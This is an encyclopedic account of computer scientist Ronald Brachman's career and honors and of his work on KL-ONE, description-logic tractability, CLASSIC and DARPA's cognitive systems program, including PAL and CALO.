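# Ronald Brachman: His Career and His Arguments about Artificial Intelligence

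## Career, posts and honors

Ronald Jay Brachman (born 1949) is an American computer scientist who works on knowledge representation, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with encoding knowledge in a form that a computer can reason with. His doctoral work led to KL-ONE, a system that gave rise to a family of formal languages called description logics. He has since spent most of his working life managing other people's research at AT&T, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Yahoo and a graduate institute in New York, while continuing to publish arguments about what AI systems lack.

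In the table below, the degree dates and the year Brachman moved to Bell Labs come from UMBC ebiquity's *Ron Brachman*, a speaker profile from his DARPA years. Most of the dates since 2002 come from *Ron Brachman*, a profile by his current employer, Schmidt Sciences.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Princeton University | B.S.E.E. (a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering) |
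| 1972 | Harvard University | S.M. (a master's degree) in applied mathematics |
| 1977 | Harvard University | Ph.D. in applied mathematics; adviser William Woods |
| Before 1985 | Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) | Research on knowledge representation |
| Before 1985 | Fairchild/Schlumberger Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Research | Research and research management |
| 1985–1996 | AT&T Bell Laboratories | Head of an AI research department, then director of a laboratory |
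| 1996–2002 | AT&T Labs | Vice president for communications services research |
| 2002–2005 | DARPA | Director, Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO) |
| 2005–2016 | Yahoo | Founder of the New York lab; later chief scientist and head of Yahoo Labs |
| 2016–2023 | Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute | Director; professor of computer science at Cornell |
| Since then | Schmidt Sciences | Distinguished Visiting Scientist |

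Brachman graduated from Princeton *summa cum laude* and wrote his Harvard thesis, *A Structural Paradigm for Representing Knowledge*, under Woods. He worked at BBN, the research firm where KL-ONE was developed, and then at the AI laboratory of Fairchild, a chip maker then owned by the oil-services company Schlumberger.

Bell Labs hired Brachman in 1985. He ran its department for AI principles and later its Software and Systems Research Laboratory. CLASSIC, a successor to KL-ONE, dates from these years. When AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996, he stayed with AT&T and helped found AT&T Labs. AI was by then only part of his job. According to his official DARPA biography, *Information Processing Technology Office*, his laboratory also worked on internet communications, human-computer interaction and secure systems, and its research went into AT&T products that several million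 people used. In 2002 he moved to DARPA to direct its newly reconstituted Information Processing Technology Office, where he set up a research effort on cognitive systems.

### Hector Levesque and the joint books

Brachman wrote much of his best-known work with Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Levesque earned all three of his degrees there, the last in 1981, and then joined the Fairchild laboratory in Palo Alto, California, where Brachman also worked. He returned to Toronto as a faculty member in 1984 and retired in 2014. The two were therefore colleagues for at most about three years, and they have worked together from different institutions in the four decades since.

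They have produced four books together:

- *Readings in Knowledge Representation* (1985), a collection of earlier papers that they edited;
- *Knowledge Representation* (1992), which they edited with the Toronto logician Raymond Reiter;
- *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004), a textbook;
- *Machines like Us: Toward AI with Common Sense* (2022), a book for general readers that calls for a science of common sense.

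In 1989, they and Reiter also founded a series of international conferences on the principles of knowledge representation and reasoning.

Levesque has also earned recognition apart from his partnership with Brachman. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave him their joint Allen Newell Award for 2020. The citation, as printed in the University of Toronto's *Hector Levesque recognized by ACM for contributions to knowledge representation and reasoning*, honors his work on "the broad core of logic-inspired artificial intelligence" and its effect on other disciplines, including databases, robotics and the study of Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Henry Kautz, a former president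 of AAAI, called both men pre-eminent in their research tradition in his review of *Machines like Us*, and pointed to influential papers they wrote separately and together.

### Yahoo, 2005–2016

Brachman went straight from DARPA to Yahoo, where he was one of the small group of managers who set up Yahoo Research. According to a company biography in the magazine Worth, he founded the research lab in New York City, wrote the basic operating procedures for the whole research organization, and acted as its main link to the company's support departments. He also created Academic Relations, which managed Yahoo's dealings with universities. This mostly administrative work suggests that Yahoo valued his knowledge of how to run a research laboratory at least as much as his own research, which had little to do with web search or advertising.

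Brachman became head of Yahoo Labs after a period of layoffs and leadership changes. In March 2012 the previous head, Prabhakar Raghavan, left just before an expected round of cuts to his team, as Research Live's *Yahoo Labs boss bound for Google ahead of cuts* (2012) reported, and Yahoo put its chief technology officer, Ash Munshi, in charge of the Labs. In April Scott Thompson, then chief executive, laid off 2,000 employees, and research was one of the units that lost the most people. Thompson left soon afterwards, and his successor, Marissa Mayer, decided to rebuild the Labs. By August 2013 Brachman was leading them as a vice president. According to eWeek's *Yahoo Rebuilding Research Division After 2012's Job Slash*, Yahoo had hired 30 researchers with doctorates in seven months and hoped to hire 20 more by the end of the year. Brachman later also became chief scientist, responsible for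 all of Yahoo's scientific work worldwide, including research, applied science and research engineering, with teams as far apart as New York and Haifa.

On February 17, 2016, Yahoo closed Yahoo Labs as a separate unit and announced that Brachman and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a vice president of research, were leaving. Most of the researchers moved into the company's product teams. One independent team remained and could work alone or with the product teams. Yahoo called the researchers in both groups Yahoo Research. Yoelle Maarek took over the independent team, and Ben Shahshahani, who had run advertising science, helped lead the researchers in the product teams.

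Maarek explained the change in a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Yahoo Labs faces big changes as two execs depart*, saying that researchers who worked inside product teams would produce innovations that improved those products. The journalist Kia Kokalitcheva (2016) wrote in *Yahoo Folds Its Research Unit Into The Rest Of Its Internet Business* that Yahoo was under heavy pressure to turn its business around or sell it, and that Mayer had presented a plan for layoffs and product closures earlier that month. Kokalitcheva found neither the closure nor the departures surprising, and noted a report that the Labs had been losing people and money for years. If that report is right, the hiring of 2013 repaired some of the damage of 2012 but did not start any lasting growth. Neither article blames the closure on the quality of the research or on how Brachman ran the Labs, and neither gives his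 own reasons for leaving.

### The Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, 2016–2023

Three months later Brachman became director of the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, a joint venture between Cornell University and the Technion, Israel's institute of technology. The institute is part of Cornell Tech, Cornell's campus for technology research and graduate teaching in New York City. The city had held a competition for universities to create a new graduate school of applied science. Cornell and the Technion won with a joint bid, and the city announced the partnership in 2011. In 2013 Irwin Jacobs, a founder of the chip company Qualcomm, and his wife Joan Klein Jacobs gave $133 million to create the institute, which is named after them.

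Cornell and the Technion take turns leading the institute. According to the Technion's May 2016 announcement, Brachman succeeded Adam Shwartz, a Technion professor who returned to the Technion as senior executive vice president and also became chair of the institute's board. Brachman took over on Cornell's turn and joined its computer science faculty. The institute was still small. Its first class of master's students, in Connective Media, had just graduated, and it expected a little over 50 master's students in the next academic year. Brachman also advised Segovia Technology, a New York startup that built software for sending cash payments to very poor people.

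The institute already had an unusual program, the Runway Startup Postdoc Program, which helps recent Ph.D.s found companies based on their research. An ordinary postdoctoral post gives a new Ph.D. a few years of further research before a permanent academic job. Runway began under Shwartz, and Brachman's task was to expand it.

Urban Tech, a program on technology for cities, is the clearest addition of Brachman's years at the institute. It launched in October 2019, with its first class due in the fall of 2020. It was the institute's third two-year master's program, after Connective Media and Health Tech, and like them led to a dual master's degree. Students were to apply machine learning, data science and product design to areas such as transport, energy, construction and real estate. Brachman argued that cities are complex systems that operate inside larger ones and so "naturally demand interdisciplinary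 study", as quoted in American Technion Society's *Jacobs Institute Launches Urban Tech Hub* (2019). The program also followed earlier work by postdocs in the same area. By the launch, Runway had produced four urban technology companies, including Maalka, whose software tracks whether buildings meet their sustainability goals, and OnSiteIQ, which uses computer vision to monitor construction sites.

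When Brachman's successor took over, Technion's *Israel Cidon joins Cornell Tech as Director* (2023) reported that the institute had incubated 42 startups, which had applied for almost 50 patents and raised more than $200 million in private funding. More than 80 percent were still in business, and together they employed well over 200 people in New York City. These totals run from the institute's founding, so they include Shwartz's time, and no published breakdown separates his share from Brachman's. The surviving companies, at least 34 of them, were small, with an average of roughly six employees each in New York. The startups raised an average of about $5 million each, which is respectable for companies that began as a postdoc's research, but one or two large successes could account for much of the total, and the announcement names no individual company.

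Cornell Tech announced the network engineer Israel Cidon as the institute's new director on August 22, 2023. Cidon had been a professor and dean at the Technion, so the post returned to the Israeli side. In September, the American Technion Society's *From Silicon Valley Smarts to Cornell Tech* (2023) described Cidon as already at work and Brachman as due to leave over the following months. Some online biographies still call Brachman the institute's director. A May 2024 interview with him, the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), also uses the old title.

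Brachman is now Distinguished Visiting Scientist at Schmidt Sciences, a research philanthropy that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded with his wife Wendy. He advises it on the technical side of its scientific programs. For the first time since the 1990s, his title is not that of the head of a laboratory, office or institute.

### Fellowships, prizes and offices

Brachman's honors fall into two groups. Some reward his research, and others reward the work of keeping a scientific field running: its societies, conferences and accounts. The ones with firm dates are these:

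| Year | Honor or office |
|---|---|
| Until 1987 | Member of AAAI's governing council |
| 1990 | Fellow of AAAI |
| 1993–2002 | Secretary-Treasurer of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) |
| 1999 | Fellow of ACM |
| 2003–2005 | President of AAAI |
| 2007 | IJCAI's Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award |

AAAI elected Brachman a fellow in 1990, in its first group of fellows. The group also included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had helped to found the field in the 1950s, as well as Levesque, Reiter and Woods. AAAI now publishes a sentence on each new fellow's contributions, but it published none for the 1990 fellows.

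AAAI presidents of that period served six years in all, two each as president-elect, president and past president. Brachman was president-elect when he arrived at DARPA and president for most of his time there, so he led the main American society for AI research while directing one of the field's large government funders. Alan Mackworth succeeded him as president in July 2005, the year Brachman moved to Yahoo. Brachman was also program chair of the association's national conference before then, and while at Yahoo he edited a series of short books on AI and machine learning for the publisher Morgan & Claypool.

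IJCAI, which runs the field's main international conference, has given its service award since 1979 to senior scientists for career-long contributions and service. Recipients include Arthur Samuel (1983), who wrote an early checkers program that learned from its own games, and Raj Reddy (2005), a pioneer of speech recognition. Brachman also received AAAI's Distinguished Service Award, during or before his time at Yahoo. While at DARPA, he received the Office of the Secretary of Defense Medal for Exceptional Public Service. He has also been a board member and treasurer of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, and was on its board when he joined the Jacobs Institute.

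He is also a fellow of the engineering society IEEE and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). His biographies omit the years, but he probably became an IEEE fellow after about 2002 and an AAAS fellow after 2016. The biography from his DARPA years mentions neither fellowship, and the one from Yahoo adds IEEE. The AAAS fellowship is still missing from the 2016 announcement but appears in his Schmidt Sciences profile.

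Brachman's most recent honor is the Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems, from the Cognitive Systems Foundation. The prize goes to scientists who have added to the understanding of human and machine intelligence by building and studying programs capable of high-level cognition, such as reasoning (University of Leeds, *Professor Cohn wins prestigious Cognitive Systems Foundation award*). Schmidt Sciences describes Brachman as a recent winner but doesn't give the year. Patrick Winston of MIT won the prize for 2019 (Cognitive Systems Foundation, 2020), and Anthony Cohn of Leeds won it for 2021. Since the Schmidt Sciences profile dates from after Brachman left the Jacobs Institute, his prize is most likely for 2022 or later.

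## Exact meaning and limited power in knowledge languages

Many AI programs of the 1970s stored knowledge in semantic networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for things or kinds of things and labeled links stand for relations between them. The links had no fixed meaning. An "is-a" link from Clyde to ELEPHANT puts an individual in a class, while the same link from ELEPHANT to MAMMAL puts one whole class inside another. A "color" link from ELEPHANT to GRAY is even more ambiguous, because it could be part of the definition of an elephant, a claim that all elephants happen to be gray, or a claim about typical elephants. Often the only way to find out what a link meant was to see what the program did with it.

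Brachman took up this problem in his Harvard thesis, as his adviser, William Woods, had in a 1975 critique. According to Brachman and Schmolze's *An Overview of the KL-ONE Knowledge Representation System* (1985), designers had used links for pointers in the computer's memory, logical relations, and arbitrary relations between words or ideas, often in a single network. The thesis offered a small, fixed set of building blocks for descriptions in any subject, and explained how more specific descriptions inherit the parts of a general one. Brachman called the result a structured inheritance network.

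KL-ONE, developed at BBN, first appeared in 1977 as an implementation of Brachman's thesis. Two BBN projects used it first: a system for presenting information and a large prototype for understanding English. DARPA paid for part of the research. By 1985 KL-ONE had at least three versions in the programming language Interlisp and several in other languages, and groups had applied it to information retrieval, computer configuration and models of office procedures.

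### Concepts, roles and the classifier

KL-ONE describes kinds of things with concepts, which Brachman and Schmolze explain using plane geometry. POLYGON is a primitive concept. Its description gives conditions that every polygon must meet, but they are not enough to identify one. Every polygon must have three or more sides that are line segments, for example, but a figure with three such sides might not be closed. TRIANGLE is a defined concept. It is defined as a polygon with exactly three sides, so anything known to meet that description is a triangle.

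The description represents the sides with a role, which is a relation between a concept's instances and other things. POLYGON's "side" role requires at least three fillers, all of them line segments. TRIANGLE inherits the role and narrows the number to three. A role is distinct from whatever fills it at the moment. When an alligator loses its tail and grows another, the two tails fill the same role at different times.

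One concept subsumes another when every possible instance of the second is an instance of the first, so POLYGON subsumes TRIANGLE. If a user describes a polygon with exactly three sides, each an inch long, without mentioning triangles, KL-ONE's classifier compares the description with those already in the hierarchy. It places the new description below every concept that subsumes it and above every concept it subsumes. The description therefore goes under TRIANGLE and inherits whatever the system stores about triangles. Brachman and Schmolze reported that the classifier was sound but incomplete, meaning that every relation it found was correct but it missed some. The misses had caused no trouble in applications up to then.

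Definition and classification both depend on concepts keeping the conditions they inherit. Many systems of the time let concepts cancel those conditions, so a three-legged elephant could cancel the four legs it inherited from ELEPHANT. Brachman attacked the practice in "I Lied about the Trees" (1985), named after a riddle whose teller describes an elephant as living in the trees and then admits that this part was a lie. If a system can cancel every property, calling something an elephant implies nothing about it, and the system cannot define anything. The classifier also stops working, because a cancellation can remove any mismatch between concepts, so FOUR-LEGGED-ELEPHANT could go either above or below THREE-LEGGED-ELEPHANT.

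Brachman and Schmolze wanted to keep "elephants typically have four legs" outside the hierarchy, as a separate rule that would apply unless there was information to the contrary. In 1985 they had not yet implemented such rules. KL-ONE's exactness therefore limited it from the start, because much of what people know about elephants, or anything else, concerns what is typical.

### The 1984 result

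KL-ONE mixed two jobs, defining terms and stating facts. Krypton, a successor that Brachman, Fikes and Levesque described in *KRYPTON* (1983), gave each job its own language. One part held definitions, such as "a person with at least three children", and the other held statements, such as "every person with at least three children owns a car". The statements were written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". A theorem prover worked on the statements and consulted the definitions between steps, so questions about definitions had to be quick to answer. Krypton's language nevertheless included an operator that, as the designers had already noticed, made checking subsumption as hard as theorem proving in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Without that operator, the check took time proportional to the square of the length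 of the descriptions.

Brachman and Levesque, in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), isolated the effect in a toy language called FL. It has names for basic concepts and roles, and four operators:

| Expression | What it describes |
|---|---|
| `(AND c1 … cn)` | Things that fit all of the concepts c1 to cn |
| `(ALL r c)` | Things whose r's, if they have any, are all c's |
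| `(SOME r)` | Things with at least one r |
| `(RESTR r c)` | The role r limited to fillers that are c's, so that `(RESTR child male)` means "son" |

The definition of subsumption is just as exact. An assignment starts with any set of individuals and gives each basic concept a subset of them and each basic role a set of pairs. The table then determines the sets for compound expressions. Concept *a* subsumes concept *b* if the set for *b* lies inside the set for *a* under every possible assignment.

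FL⁻ is the same language without RESTR. To decide whether *a* subsumes *b* in FL⁻, a short matching procedure is enough:

1. Remove nested ANDs, so that `(AND x (AND y z))` becomes `(AND x y z)`.
2. Merge all the ALL expressions that concern the same role.
3. Check each part of *a*. A basic concept or a SOME expression must also appear in *b*. For a part `(ALL r x)`, *b* must contain some `(ALL r y)` such that *x* subsumes *y*, which the same procedure decides.

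For example, the procedure can test whether *a*, `(AND person (ALL child doctor))`, subsumes *b*, `(AND male person (ALL child (AND doctor rich)))`. Neither expression needs flattening or merging. The first part of *a*, `person`, appears in *b*. The second part is an ALL expression about `child`, and *b* has one too, so the procedure checks whether `doctor` subsumes `(AND doctor rich)`. It does, because `doctor` appears in `(AND doctor rich)`. Therefore *a* subsumes *b*, which means that a man whose children are all rich doctors is a person whose children are all doctors.

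In the other direction the procedure fails because `male` does not appear in *a*. Brachman and Levesque proved that the procedure fails only when something could fit one description and not the other. They did this by constructing a small world for each kind of mismatch. The world for this mismatch has two individuals, 0 and 1, who both have 1 as their only child. Both are rich doctors and persons, but only 1 is male, so 0 fits *a* and not *b*. The whole procedure takes O(n²) time, so doubling the length of the descriptions roughly quadruples the work at most.

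With RESTR in the language, the same kind of matching can give wrong answers. The paper's example compares these two descriptions:

- d1: `(AND person (ALL child doctor))`
- d2: `(AND (AND person (ALL child rich)) (AND male (ALL (RESTR child rich) (AND doctor (SOME (RESTR specialty surgery))))))`

In English, d1 is a person whose children are all doctors. d2 is a male person whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors with a surgery specialty. Every d2 is a d1, since all his children are rich and all the rich ones are doctors. But a matching algorithm looks in d2 for an ALL expression about `child`, finds `(ALL child rich)`, checks whether `doctor` subsumes `rich`, and returns no. The information about doctors is under a different role, "rich child", so a program must combine the two expressions to get the right answer.

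FL has no operator for "not" or "or", but its RESTR operator introduces both indirectly. For example, saying that all of someone's rich children are doctors means that each child is either not rich or a doctor. With enough such expressions, a program has to reason through combinations of cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

Brachman and Levesque made this precise by translating propositional formulas into FL. Their translation uses two roles, R and S, and two basic concepts, A and B. Each individual represents a row of a truth table, in which a letter p is true if the individual has an R that is a p. The translation of a formula describes things all of whose S's either belong to B or are rows that make the formula true. One formula then implies another exactly when the translation of the second subsumes the translation of the first. A fast test for subsumption in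 FL would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula is contradictory. Testing for contradiction is co-NP-complete, and computer scientists strongly believe that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every formula, so subsumption in FL is intractable.

Brachman and Levesque called the jump from FL⁻ to FL a "computational cliff" and warned against trusting intuition about where such cliffs lie. They had added two apparently stronger features to FL⁻, minimum numbers of fillers and chains of roles such as "child of a child", and subsumption remained tractable with both.

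Later work showed that subsumption was harder than it had first appeared. The 1984 paper states that subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete, which sets both a lower and an upper limit on its difficulty. The 1985 version claims only the lower limit, and the problem turned out to be PSPACE-complete, a class that theorists believe to be harder still. In *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK* (1988), Nebel proved that subsumption was also intractable in BACK and KANDOR, two working successors of KL-ONE. KANDOR was deliberately small, and its designer had believed that subsumption in it was tractable. KL-ONE itself allowed a concept to require that two chains of roles lead to the same things, as in "a message whose sender is the supervisor of its recipient". Two results from 1989 showed that this feature makes subsumption undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer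 every subsumption question correctly, however long it runs. Better programming therefore could not have made the KL-ONE classifier complete.

### Whether to restrict the language

In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) treated a knowledge representation system as a utility that a larger program calls on, as it might call on a routine for arithmetic. Their example is a robot that needs to know whether it is raining or where its umbrella is before it can act. Such a robot is useless if it stalls over a minor question, though a mathematician may be happy to let a theorem prover run for months. They did not consider good average performance enough, because nobody could say what an average case was.

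They considered faster hardware and better theorem provers, but neither guarantees an answer. Stopping the program after a fixed time does, but then nobody can explain what "unknown" means without referring to the details of that program. The remaining option was to limit what the language can express. In their view, the power of first-order logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". An ordinary database, which is an extreme case of a limited language, can record that a course belongs to the mathematics department, but not that it belongs to either mathematics or history, so a program can answer questions by looking things up and counting.

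Levesque and Brachman's position was more modest than its critics sometimes suggested. They called restricting the language a "pseudo-solution" too, denied that any one language is best, and conceded that a system that acquires its knowledge piecemeal may need all of first-order logic.

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, answered from experience with NIKL, another descendant of KL-ONE. They objected mainly that a restricted language is no longer general-purpose. Users who cannot express a definition must either enter the concept as a primitive, which the classifier can do little with, or build their own machinery outside the system, which brings back the intractability in a different way in every application. Doyle and Patil also objected to classifying by definitions alone. Doctors need to classify diseases by whether they are treatable, but that depends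 on the current state of medicine, not on the meaning of a disease's name.

They also attacked the standard of speed. They argued that for any guaranteed response time, some task needs a faster one, and that a worst-case guarantee doesn't reflect how much an answer is worth to the person waiting for it. They proposed fully expressive languages with classifiers that may miss some relations, and a system that weighs the resources each inference would use against its benefit.

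Borgida and Patel-Schneider replied in *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic* (1994) that an incomplete classifier creates a practical problem for people building on it, who need to know exactly which inferences it will make. They also objected to complete reasoners for rich languages, because nobody can predict when one will run for an unreasonable time. This answers Doyle and Patil's remedy better than their complaint, since a predictable system is still of little use to someone whose definitions it cannot express.

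### CLASSIC and PROSE

The dispute was partly about what real applications need, and AT&T had such applications. *CLASSIC* (1989), by Borgida, Brachman and colleagues, introduced a deliberately restricted description logic of the same name. Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues then wrote a users' guide, *Living with CLASSIC* (1991), with wine as the running example. In CLASSIC, a Chardonnay wine is a wine whose grapes include Chardonnay, and a regional course is one whose food and drink come from the same region. *Living with CLASSIC* acknowledges that the language limits what users can say so that its inferences stay fast, and includes a chapter of tricks for working around the lack of negation, disjunction and defaults.

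PROSE, the best-documented application, configured telephone equipment for AT&T Network Systems. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) called it the first successful product they knew of to use a KL-ONE-style language. Its first task was the DACS IV-2000, a machine for routing digital signals. A full installation had nine equipment frames, chosen from thirteen types, and could cost over a million dollars. There were perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations. Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification generally took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button and produce a price quote in a few minutes. The same knowledge base also checked configurations that customers had worked out themselves.

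Maintenance mattered as much as speed. The best-known earlier configurator, R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation, stored its knowledge as thousands of if-then rules, and 40 to 50 percent of that knowledge changed every year. Some AT&T products changed almost as fast. CLASSIC's consistency checks caught many errors as developers entered new product knowledge, and product experts could read the definitions with a little help.

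Wright and colleagues had no major problems from the lack of negation and full disjunction, which counts against Doyle and Patil's prediction. But PROSE needed more than the description language. On one type of shelf, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots, so the maximum number of one kind is seven minus the number of the other. CLASSIC's concepts cannot express that subtraction, so the developers wrote it as a computed rule that uses a separate routine. This is a mild case of what Doyle and Patil had described, in which users go outside the language for what it leaves out. Telephone equipment is also a favorable test because engineers design it from a fixed list of parts with exact limits, and few subjects come so close to having complete definitions.

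In *"Reducing" CLASSIC to Practice*, Brachman (1992) drew on this experience to argue that researchers in his field were publishing worst-case complexity results and solutions to technical puzzles but rarely made clear what had to be given up to turn a theory into a tool. Building CLASSIC had meant giving up a good deal, and its users included people with no training in knowledge representation.

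CLASSIC lets a definition name particular individuals, as in "a wine whose body is either Full or Medium". This brings back disjunction, and with it the need to check many combinations of cases. The developers kept the feature and used an algorithm that misses some inferences, a compromise that Levesque and Brachman had rejected in 1985. Borgida and Patel-Schneider later changed the formal meaning of individuals slightly to fit the program, and proved that the algorithm finds every subsumption that follows under the new meaning, in polynomial time. The reasoner was still incomplete by the usual standard, but users had an exact account of what it would infer. By the mid-1990s, according to *Description Logic in Practice*, AT&T had distributed CLASSIC to more than 85 universities.

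### From CLASSIC to the web

Description logics reached their widest use through OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a standard in 2004. Deborah McGuinness and Peter Patel-Schneider, co-authors of the CLASSIC guide, helped write the standard, and its official tutorial uses a wine example that goes back to CLASSIC. OWL's designers did not fully follow Brachman and Levesque's advice. Its main version is far more expressive than FL, with full negation and disjunction, and its worst-case complexity is far higher. It became practical because researchers in the 1990s found reasoning methods that are fast on most of the definitions people write. Levesque and Brachman had been unwilling to rely on this kind of average-case success.

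The same tradeoff appears in OWL 2, the 2009 revision, which defines three restricted versions of the language for users who need guaranteed speed. One of them, OWL 2 EL, keeps subsumption tractable with different restrictions from those of FL⁻. It drops ALL but keeps the combination of SOME and RESTR, so it can express "has a child who is a doctor" but not "all of whose children are doctors". This suits medicine, still one of the main uses of OWL. SNOMED CT, a terminology for electronic health records with more than 350,000 concepts, relies on definitions of this kind, such as "an infection caused by a bacterium", and its maintainers run a classifier to work out where each concept belongs.

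## Building whole intelligent systems: DARPA and AAAI

KL-ONE and CLASSIC addressed one part of an intelligent system, storing knowledge and reasoning with it. As director of IPTO at DARPA, Brachman could also fund work on the other parts. He argued that intelligence comes from perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action working closely together, and not from any one of them alone.

He took the same argument to his colleagues as president of AAAI. In his 2005 presidential address, published as *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2006), Brachman described a common belief that AI had broken up over 25 years into specialties whose researchers had little interest in each other's work. That was awkward for a society meant to serve the whole field. Worse, in his view, a divided field has no place for research on how components work together, which is needed if intelligent behavior comes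 from the interaction of components that "individually in isolation are not intelligent". He called for grand challenges and more attention to architecture, the plan of how a system's parts fit together.

Daniel Bobrow (2005) took a similar view in *AAAI: It's Time for Large-Scale Systems*, where he said the most important challenge facing AI was getting components to interact in larger systems. Researchers disagreed more about why the field had split. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, partly blamed extravagant predictions. When these predictions failed, researchers decided they had been using the wrong tools or forms of representation, and each new fashion produced another faction. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, were kinder, arguing that each specialty is so hard that it needs its own methods and community. On that account, the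 split was partly a side effect of progress, and only an outside sponsor with a lot of money was likely to reverse it.

### The call for cognitive systems

In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002), IPTO's director and his deputy, argued that fast processors and cheap memory had tempted engineers into building systems too large for people to understand, maintain or protect, and that more speed would only make this worse. They wanted a new kind of computer system that understood its own purpose well enough to take over some of its own upkeep.

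On June 14, 2002, DARPA (2002) invited proposals for what it called cognitive systems. Such a system would:

- reason in a variety of ways, using a large store of knowledge;
- learn from experience and improve;
- explain itself and accept instructions in natural terms;
- be aware of its own behavior;
- respond robustly to surprises.

DARPA also wanted systems that could imagine scenarios and plan for them. In a speech at the agency's DARPATech conference that year, Brachman connected this with the "failures of imagination" that people were discussing after the attacks of September 11. His standard for learning was that a cognitive system should "perform better on day two than it did on day one". Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004) gives the example of a military radio that remembers where on a patrol route the reception is poor and warns its user to finish transmitting before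 getting there.

AI researchers had promised much of this before. In response, Brachman and Lemnios argued that computers would soon match the processing power of animal brains, that neuroscience had advanced quickly in the 1990s, and that AI programs were already used in spacecraft, speech recognition and data mining. They conceded that none of these developments was decisive alone and that the risk was significant.

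### The architecture sketch

IPTO used a simple diagram of a cognitive architecture to organize its projects. At the center are three types of process, which run in parallel:

- **Reactive processes** are fast and automatic. An experienced driver's moment-to-moment control of a car is reactive, even though the driver once had to learn it.
- **Deliberative processes** are most of what people mean by thinking, such as working out which way to turn to reach a destination.
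- **Reflective processes** deal with the system's own reasoning. A person who notices that an approach is getting nowhere, and stops to look for another, is reflecting.

The system takes in information through sensors and a perception layer, and acts on the world through effectors such as wheels or a speech synthesizer. It has a short-term memory and a long-term memory, and the long-term memory holds both concepts and sentences, much like the two languages of Krypton. The components influence one another in every direction. For example, what the system already knows affects what it perceives, and reflection can interrupt deliberation. Brachman hoped systems would handle surprises mainly through reflection, because a system that can step back from a problem may find a way out of it.

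The diagram has no box for learning. Brachman thought learning a skill, learning a language and finding patterns in data were too different to belong to one component, so he expected learning to happen throughout the system.

Brachman, Gunning and Burke illustrate the idea with someone assembling a wooden desk, a job that requires more than one ability. To notice that a drawer is upside down, the person has to see the drawer and know what drawers are for. The person must combine that with the written instructions and earlier experience of screws and boards, then act, and then look again to check that the action worked.

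They also distinguish this kind of integration from the ordinary engineering task of getting programs to exchange data. Their best example comes from the Pilot's Associate, a DARPA project of the 1980s to build an assistant for fighter pilots. A team at Lockheed had carefully checked that its five expert systems could communicate, but when the team put them together, each followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The team fixed this with a shared graph of plans and goals, which linked all five systems to what the pilot was trying to do. The episode supports Brachman's claim that integration is a research problem of its own, because the combined system failed even though its parts could communicate.

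The IPTO diagram, though, left most of the hard design questions open. It shows which parts of a system should influence each other, but not how the system should resolve a conflict between, say, its visual input and its memory. Brachman admitted in 2002 that the details needed a lot of work, and he and his co-authors later described the diagram as a framework for discussion, not a prescription.

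### How much DARPA spent

The initiative's first large program was PAL, which DARPA said at different times stood for "Perceptive Assistant that Learns" or "Personalized Assistant that Learns". DARPA was spending $29 million a year on it in 2004, according to Nextgov's profile of Brachman, *DARPA tech chief envisions the future*.

The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) lists a total of zero for cognitive computing in fiscal 2004, although DARPA did spend money on it that year under an older budget heading. Those amounts appear only in brackets beside the individual programs. PAL shares a line with Cognitive C4ISR, a program for military command systems.

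| Fiscal year | PAL and Cognitive C4ISR | All cognitive computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $31.0 million | Under an older heading |
| 2005 | $45.4 million | $149.8 million |
| 2006 (request) | $57.2 million | $200.8 million |
| 2007 (plan) | $63.1 million | $241.0 million |

The 2004 figure agrees well with Nextgov's and leaves about $2 million for the other program. DARPA planned to spend more each year, up to $309 million in 2011. On that plan, the total from 2005 onward would pass $1 billion only in fiscal 2009, about four years after Brachman left. A figure of $1 billion therefore fits the planned cost of the initiative he started much better than IPTO's spending on it while he was director.

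### PAL and CALO

PAL's goal was software that would do the work of an executive assistant, first in an office and later for military commanders. David Gunning (2004), the program's manager, explained in *Beyond Science Fiction* why the software had to learn. In his example, a visitor to DARPA's headquarters finds a better route with each trip, while a car's navigation system gives the same route every time. If the visitor takes the train instead, the navigation system is useless. Gunning called such systems brittle, meaning they fail badly just outside the task their programmers had in mind.

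DARPA chose two teams, and each had to produce a working prototype every year for five years. Carnegie Mellon University's project was called RADAR. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, led the larger project, CALO (the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). SRI received $22 million in 2003, according to its *75 Years of Innovation: Siri*. SRI's *Artificial intelligence: CALO* puts the effort at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Five years at $29 million is $145 million, so the $150 million probably covers all of PAL, although some accounts assign it to CALO alone.

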